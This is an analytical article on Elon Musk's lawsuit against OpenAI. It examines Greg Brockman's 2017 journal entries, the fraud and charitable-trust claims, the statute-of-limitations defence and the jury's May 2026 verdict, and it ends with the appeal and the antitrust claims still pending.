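The narrower denial is quite convincing. Musk had made his money conditional on a commitment, and he did not act as though he had received one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Musk had told Birchall in August, before he set the condition, to keep holding back the $5 million. The broader denial depends on whether the September assurances, and Brockman's later promise to "try our best to remain a non-profit", count as commitments.

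### "His story will correctly be"

Further down, still before the meeting, Brockman wrote that he could not see them becoming a for-profit "without a very nasty fight". He wrote that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about "still wanting to do the for profit just without him".

Musk's lawyers ended their quotation at "for profit", leaving out the words "just without him". Those words narrow Musk's grievance. He had known since July that Brockman wanted a for-profit, so he could hardly claim to have been deceived about that. But he might not have known in November that Brockman still wanted one and wanted it without him.

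The same words are a problem for OpenAI's defence that the preference for a B-corp "was not a secret" because the founders had shared their thinking with Musk and his staff. OpenAI's example is a conversation with Zilis in October about whether a B-corp *with* Musk was still possible. In November, Brockman noted Zilis's own doubts about how a nonprofit could ever raise billions. Neither conversation is evidence that anyone told Musk about a company that would exclude him.

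Brockman was imagining a future quarrel that would never have happened if OpenAI had not converted. But he already wanted the for-profit when he wrote the line, and by writing "correctly," he conceded that Musk would have a point. The message he had drafted for Musk was accurate, but it left out the fact Musk would have cared about most. So OpenAI may be right that nobody lied to Musk in November and still have no good answer to the charge that its founders kept something from him.

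### Removing Musk, and the line about stealing

Shortly before that prediction, Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". OpenAI explains that Musk seemed intent on building a competitor at Tesla whatever they did, and that his departure would have ended the deadlock over control. But the founders had not agreed to force him out. Altman wanted Musk to "stay on board, not go to war". Brockman recorded "Ilya feeling like we morally should not be kicking elon out", and Sutskever's view that they should try to make the nonprofit work and persuade him to stay. Brockman testified that the three had considered voting Musk off the board but he and Sutskever decided it felt "wrong", according to *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*.

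At the meeting, Musk complained that Bill Gates had not even stopped by the office and that he himself had never expected to supply 70% of the cash. He said donors who saw a figure of $10 billion would "run to the hills". But he was "super supportive" of their trying, and offered to reduce his own title if that would attract someone else. Brockman thought the meeting could not have gone better. He also recorded a further "realization" that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him [Musk]", meaning "to convert to a b-corp without him". He wrote that this would be "pretty morally bankrupt", "and he's really not an idiot".

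Molo presented the line to the jury almost as an admission of theft, and Lopatto called it probably the most solid thing Musk's team had produced so far. According to AIChief, Brockman testified that he had been considering whether to remove Musk from the board. When Molo accused him of inventing this explanation for the trial, OpenAI's lawyer read out two more sentences from the entry. In them, Brockman called firing Musk the "real decision" and wrote that they seemed "converged" on doing it. Lopatto and Field thought that these sentences vindicated Brockman and that Molo's question had been misleading.

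The two sentences make his explanation believable, but the word "converged" in them also suggests that the founders had come close to deciding to remove Musk. OpenAI did not print the sentences in January, when it wrote that the founders had "privately considered" removing him.

Brockman's explanation also covers only half of what he wrote. He defined the theft as converting without Musk, and removing Musk from the board would only be a step towards that. But a man who calls something morally bankrupt is usually giving himself a reason not to do it. The line is good evidence that he felt Musk had a moral claim on the nonprofit, but it only weakly supports the idea that he planned to ignore that claim. It is harder to tell whether he had the 2019 conversion in mind, because Musk had by then left by his own choice.

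Six days after telling Musk that they would raise money in the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that "maybe we should just flip to a for-profit", followed by "making money for us sounds great and all", Lopatto reported. He testified that he had been expressing frustration, not describing a plan. When Molo asked whether he had rehearsed that answer, he said no. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned him later, he connected the remark to unsuccessful fundraising. Lopatto was willing to believe his account of the "steal" line but found this one less believable.

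"Maybe" does suggest a passing thought. But Brockman had worried about what it would mean to convert after three months, and less than a week had gone by when he wrote this entry. OpenAI didn't mention the entry in its January post, although it damages the company's account that the founders had decided to give nonprofit fundraising a proper try.

### "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

AIChief reports that in an earlier entry, which contains his best-known line, Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon", asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, and then asked, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" Fortune adds that he thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

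Sherwood News dates the entry to 21 August 2018, but the year must be wrong, because Musk had left the board six months earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) and TechCentral's *Greg Brockman’s diary takes centre stage in Musk vs OpenAI* (2026) both give 2017. The month is less clear, because Fortune gives September, while Cohen describes an August entry about money and the mission and a September entry about Musk. In either case, Brockman wrote the line during the negotiations over shares and control, weeks before the November entry.

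Brockman testified that he was at "a fork in the road". He and his co-founders could accept Musk's terms, or reject them and expect Musk to leave and start his own AI company, in which case they would start theirs. The choice made a large difference to him financially. The September table of shareholdings gave him 11.01%, so the company would have had to be worth about $9.1 billion for his stake to reach $1 billion. If the four founders had divided their combined share equally, as he first wanted, about $4.7 billion would have been enough. Both figures ignore later dilution.

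Musk's lawyers were right that Brockman had a personal interest in the outcome. He admitted in his deposition that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation that "definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. But a person can want both to get rich and to build AGI for everyone's benefit, and most founders of mission-driven companies probably do. Musk was asking for a majority of the shares at the time. To show that Brockman had abandoned the mission, Musk would need a case where the two aims conflicted and Brockman chose the money. The $1B entry is not such a case, because the money and Brockman's objection to Musk's control both gave him reason to reject Musk's terms.

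Molo tried to use Brockman's present wealth to show the missing conflict. Brockman disclosed at trial that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, though he had put no money of his own into OpenAI. Molo repeatedly asked why he had not given the other $29 billion to the charity, if $1 billion would have satisfied him. Brockman replied that OpenAI's nonprofit now held more than $150 billion of equity, built through "hard work, blood, sweat, and tears" since Musk left. Lopatto found these answers nervous and unconvincing. They are a fair test of his generosity in 2026, but weak evidence of what he intended in 2017, when nobody knew whether the company would be worth anything.

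Molo also raised possible conflicts of interest. OpenAI had made deals with several companies in which Brockman had invested, including a $10 billion chip order from Cerebras in December 2025. Brockman said he had told Zilis about his Cerebras shares, but he had no proof of telling Musk. Altman's family office had also paid part of Brockman's compensation, which led Birchall to write that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance toward Sam". Molo called this a side deal that Musk had not known about. Lopatto noted that the email chain showed Altman had told Birchall about it, and Birchall had then told Musk.

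The smallest sum, a $100,000 donation that Brockman promised but never paid, may have done him the most harm. In 2015 he emailed Marissa Mayer, then the head of Yahoo, to ask for a donation, and wrote "I'm personally donating $100,000". When Molo asked "You lied?", Brockman disputed the word. The unpaid pledge doesn't prove that he never meant to pay, but he had used it to ask someone else for money, and Musk was accusing him of much the same thing on a larger scale.

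## What the documents could prove in court

Under California law, someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it can be liable for fraud. Musk's lawyers valued Brockman's journal mainly as evidence that this intention was missing. They also had to prove that Altman or Brockman had given Musk an assurance meant to influence him, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost something as a result. Most of the evidence for these other points had to come from emails and payment records.

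### The fraud claim

In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI pointed out that Musk's complaint based its fraud claim on two messages from September 2017: Altman's email about his enthusiasm for the nonprofit, and Zilis's report that Altman and Brockman wanted to keep it. OpenAI called these statements "at best, expressions of present feeling". It cited a 1996 ruling that a defendant's claim to be "committed" to a company was too vague to count as fraud.

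Gonzalez Rogers had earlier called it a "toss-up" whether Musk had identified binding promises. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, she sided with him, holding that the statements concerned a potential fact, "the existence and maintenance of the non-profit structure". OpenAI's argument works well for Altman's email but less well for Zilis's message that almost everyone at OpenAI had learned the for-profit was not happening. Musk could reasonably take that message as news of a decision.

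An assurance is not fraudulent if the speaker means it and later changes his mind. Altman reassured Musk almost seven weeks before Brockman wrote the 6 November entry, so the entry is weak evidence of what Altman intended in September. Altman had also told the staff that the for-profit plan had been dropped. His September assurances were probably sincere, though limited.

The journal is much stronger evidence of deception in the later assurances. In November, Brockman wrote that he had told Musk they wanted to get more results in the nonprofit and raise money there. Six days later he wrote about flipping to a for-profit. Gonzalez Rogers observed that he put this under the heading "our plan", which makes it harder to believe his testimony that he was expressing frustration rather than describing a plan. At the end of January 2018, he told Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.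 If anyone deceived Musk, it was most likely Brockman, in those three months. By the January 2026 order, Musk's lawyers were relying on statements from late 2017 and early 2018 as well as the two from September.

OpenAI's motion did not separately dispute that the founders meant to influence Musk. His ultimatum had made it obvious that his money depended on their answer. But Brockman also wrote in November that they wanted Musk out, which makes it less clear that he was trying to keep the donations coming. He may have cared more about avoiding the "very nasty fight" he predicted. That would still be a reason to mislead Musk, but it would give weaker support to a claim about lost donations.

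### What Musk gave, and whether he relied on anyone

Musk gave about $38 million in cash, a little under 30% of the $133.2 million that OpenAI reported receiving from all donors between 2016 and 2020. He also gave four Teslas, which went as bonuses to four employees he had named.

Musk stopped his quarterly gifts of $5 million in August 2017, a month before the first assurance. After he left the board in February 2018, he gave just under $10 million more, all of it for rent. This timing was awkward for the fraud claim because the journal better supports the charge of insincerity for the later assurances, but Musk gave less money after those.

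OpenAI argued that Musk had not believed the assurances. Musk testified at his deposition that he had "felt he was being tricked" in 2017 and had begun to suspect that Altman and Brockman really wanted a closed, profit-maximising company. He answered that they had then reassured him, and that he agreed to keep donating once he understood that OpenAI would continue as an open-source nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers held that suspicion was not the same as knowledge, and that a jury could take his continued payments as a sign of trust.

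The payments are weak evidence that Musk paid because he believed what the founders had told him. He started paying the rent a year before the first assurance, and he kept paying it for 18 months after OpenAI publicly announced a for-profit subsidiary. Only the rent from September 2017 to March 2019 fits that theory well. If the payments were fairly even, those months account for roughly $5 million of the $12.7 million he paid in rent.

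Fortune (2026) reported that Musk sought far more, up to $134 billion, which he wanted to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. The figure was based on what OpenAI and Microsoft had gained, not on what he had lost. According to *Pretrial Order No. 2* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, his damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed 50 to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. Wazzan based this range partly on Musk's share of the early donations and partly on the equity once proposed for him, so the 2017 share negotiations that OpenAI cited against Musk also helped him calculate damages.

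### The charitable trust claim

For his charitable trust claim, Musk did not have to prove that anyone had lied. He argued that OpenAI had broken the two conditions on his gifts, open source and nonprofit status, by moving its staff and technology into a company. If he was right, OpenAI could be liable even if Brockman had meant everything he told Musk. But nothing Brockman wrote in 2017 could add conditions afterwards to gifts Musk had made without them.

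The parties disagreed about how specific a gift's purpose must be to create a trust. Under the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of trust law that California courts often consult, a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, but a gift for a specific purpose does. OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts were general. Its tax filings and audited accounts listed no restricted donations, and Musk, who had access to them, never objected. OpenAI also argued that the conditions his lawyers named only repeated the aims in its founding documents, which bind a charity regardless of who donates to it.

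Gonzalez Rogers replied that a purpose can be specific enough even when it matches the charity's own mission. Her example was a gift to a hospital to support medical research. But she left it to the jury to decide whether Musk had attached his two conditions.

OpenAI had the better documents on whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts. It drew up the accounts itself, but some of them date from years before the lawsuit, and a donor who thought he had imposed conditions might have noticed that the accounts didn't mention them. Musk could point to the founding certificate and his 2015 emails, which establish the charity's purpose but not that it could never own a company. The journal adds only Brockman's remark that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him", which is no evidence of what conditions Musk had attached.

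OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to sue because he had not given it money directly. He first gave through YC.org, which accepted donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and then through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but can still advise the fund where to send it. The judge held that Musk could sue because he had advised the funds to pay OpenAI and they had done so. She later kept the jury from hearing that neither California's nor Delaware's attorney general had objected to OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

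### The order of 15 January 2026

The order denied OpenAI summary judgment on all four claims. Gonzalez Rogers had to read the evidence in Musk's favour, so her remark that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive meant that a jury might read them that way, not that she had found he deceived anyone. She left reliance and timing to the jury for the same reason.

The order is also not fully reliable on what the documents say. In her legal analysis, the judge wrote that Brockman could not say he was committed to the nonprofit because that would be "a lie". She left out his condition, that it would be a lie if they were doing a B-corp three months later, though she had quoted it in full a few pages earlier. Her summary of the facts says Musk insisted that OpenAI "remain" a philanthropic endeavour, which repeats his lawyers' misreading of the September call. She also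 attributes Karpathy's phrase about Tesla as a "cash cow" to Musk, an error that favours OpenAI. None of these errors clearly changes the result, since Musk needed only a plausible reading, but anyone who quotes the documents from the order risks repeating them.

### What Musk knew before he sued

OpenAI's best defence came from documents that Musk had written or received. OpenAI stressed that the three-year time limit for fraud claims could start running before he had actual knowledge, once he had facts that would make a reasonable person suspicious enough to investigate.

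Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP, the planned for-profit subsidiary, on 31 August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement on 6 March 2019. Musk did not respond to either. On 11 March, after press reports about the new company, Musk asked Altman to make clear to the public that Musk had "no financial interest" in OpenAI's for-profit side. In July, Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. When Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 language model in September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

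After the March 2019 message, Musk could not plausibly deny knowing that OpenAI had a for-profit arm. His 2020 posts probably hurt the trust claim more. Musk said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI be open source and a nonprofit, and almost four years before he sued, he publicly complained that it was no longer open and that a large company controlled it.

Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he could not have understood how far until 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. A nonprofit can own a company without abandoning its mission, so he could know about OpenAI LP without knowing that the company would take over. Altman had also made the arrangement sound modest, telling him in March 2019 that investors knew "they should never expect a profit". In fact, investors' returns were capped at more than $250 billion, and the nonprofit would receive only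 what exceeded the cap. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the size of the cap or the transfer of substantially all the nonprofit's assets to the company.

These omissions are the strongest part of Musk's reply, and some of Microsoft's internal documents support it. In March 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, read about Altman's commercial plans and wondered in an email whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". He could not imagine that they had paid to gather researchers so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". But the email also hurts Musk, because Scott saw the problem at once from an outline of the plans, and Musk received a term sheet less than six months later.

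Musk also relied on a 2022 text complaining of a "bait and switch". It fits his account of a late discovery and falls within three years of the lawsuit, but it does not show that he had no reason to investigate in 2020. Musk tried to add posts that an OpenAI executive wrote when leaving in May 2024, to show that Musk could not have found out sooner. The judge excluded them because Musk had already said that he reached his conclusion and hired lawyers in 2023.

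### The claims that reached the jury

On 24 April 2026, three days before jury selection, Gonzalez Rogers granted Musk's request to "streamline" the case by dropping both fraud claims. That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. Molo was therefore no longer trying to prove fraud when he questioned Brockman about the journal in front of the jury.

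Dropping the fraud claim may have helped Musk with the time limit for suing. OpenAI argued that the time limit for suing over a false assurance started running in September 2017, when Musk began to suspect he was being misled. A breach of trust could begin only when OpenAI did something with the charity's assets, which it did no earlier than 2019. Musk also no longer had to prove what Brockman intended or that he had believed Brockman.

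The time limits still applied. The American Bazaar gave a different cut-off date for each count, based on when Musk sued OpenAI, in August 2024, and when he added Microsoft as a defendant that November.

| Claim | Against | Time limit | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Two years | 5 August 2022 |
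| Aiding the breach | Microsoft | Three years | 14 November 2021 |

In his closing argument, Molo told the jury that the case depended on Altman's honesty: "If you cannot trust him, if you don't believe him, they cannot win," according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). This was wrong about the limitations defence, because a juror could distrust everything Altman said and still conclude from Musk's own messages that he had sued too late. Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, told the jurors that no document and no other witness corroborated Musk.

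### The verdict of 18 May 2026

After a three-week trial, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Their verdict was advisory, as it can be for claims that judges decide themselves. Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case immediately, according to a Reuters report quoted by Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

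Her remark is consistent with her refusal in January to end the case on the same ground, because she had then asked only whether a reasonable jury could believe Musk's timeline. During the trial, commentators had taken that refusal as a hopeful sign for him. *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* argued that she would have decided the defence before trial if it were straightforward. This argument read too much into a ruling that left the question open.

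Both sides then exaggerated what the jury had decided. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts", as the Daily Journal reported. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken it. But the verdict was more than a technicality, because the jurors judged the evidence when they rejected his claim that he could not have known enough to sue until 2023.

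### The appeal

Musk said after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because when he should have known is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Swift (2026) reported on 26 May, in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal. It is unclear whether they have filed it. Musk still has claims pending, and a losing party in federal court must usually wait for final judgment on every claim before appealing, unless the judge enters judgment on some of them separately.

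Those are mainly antitrust claims about OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft, which Judge Gonzalez Rogers had set aside for a second phase. On 1 July she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate them and any other claims without a final judgment (MLex, *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*, 2026). Nine days later, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reported that Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider the antitrust claims, though it noted that Gonzalez Rogers was sceptical of them.
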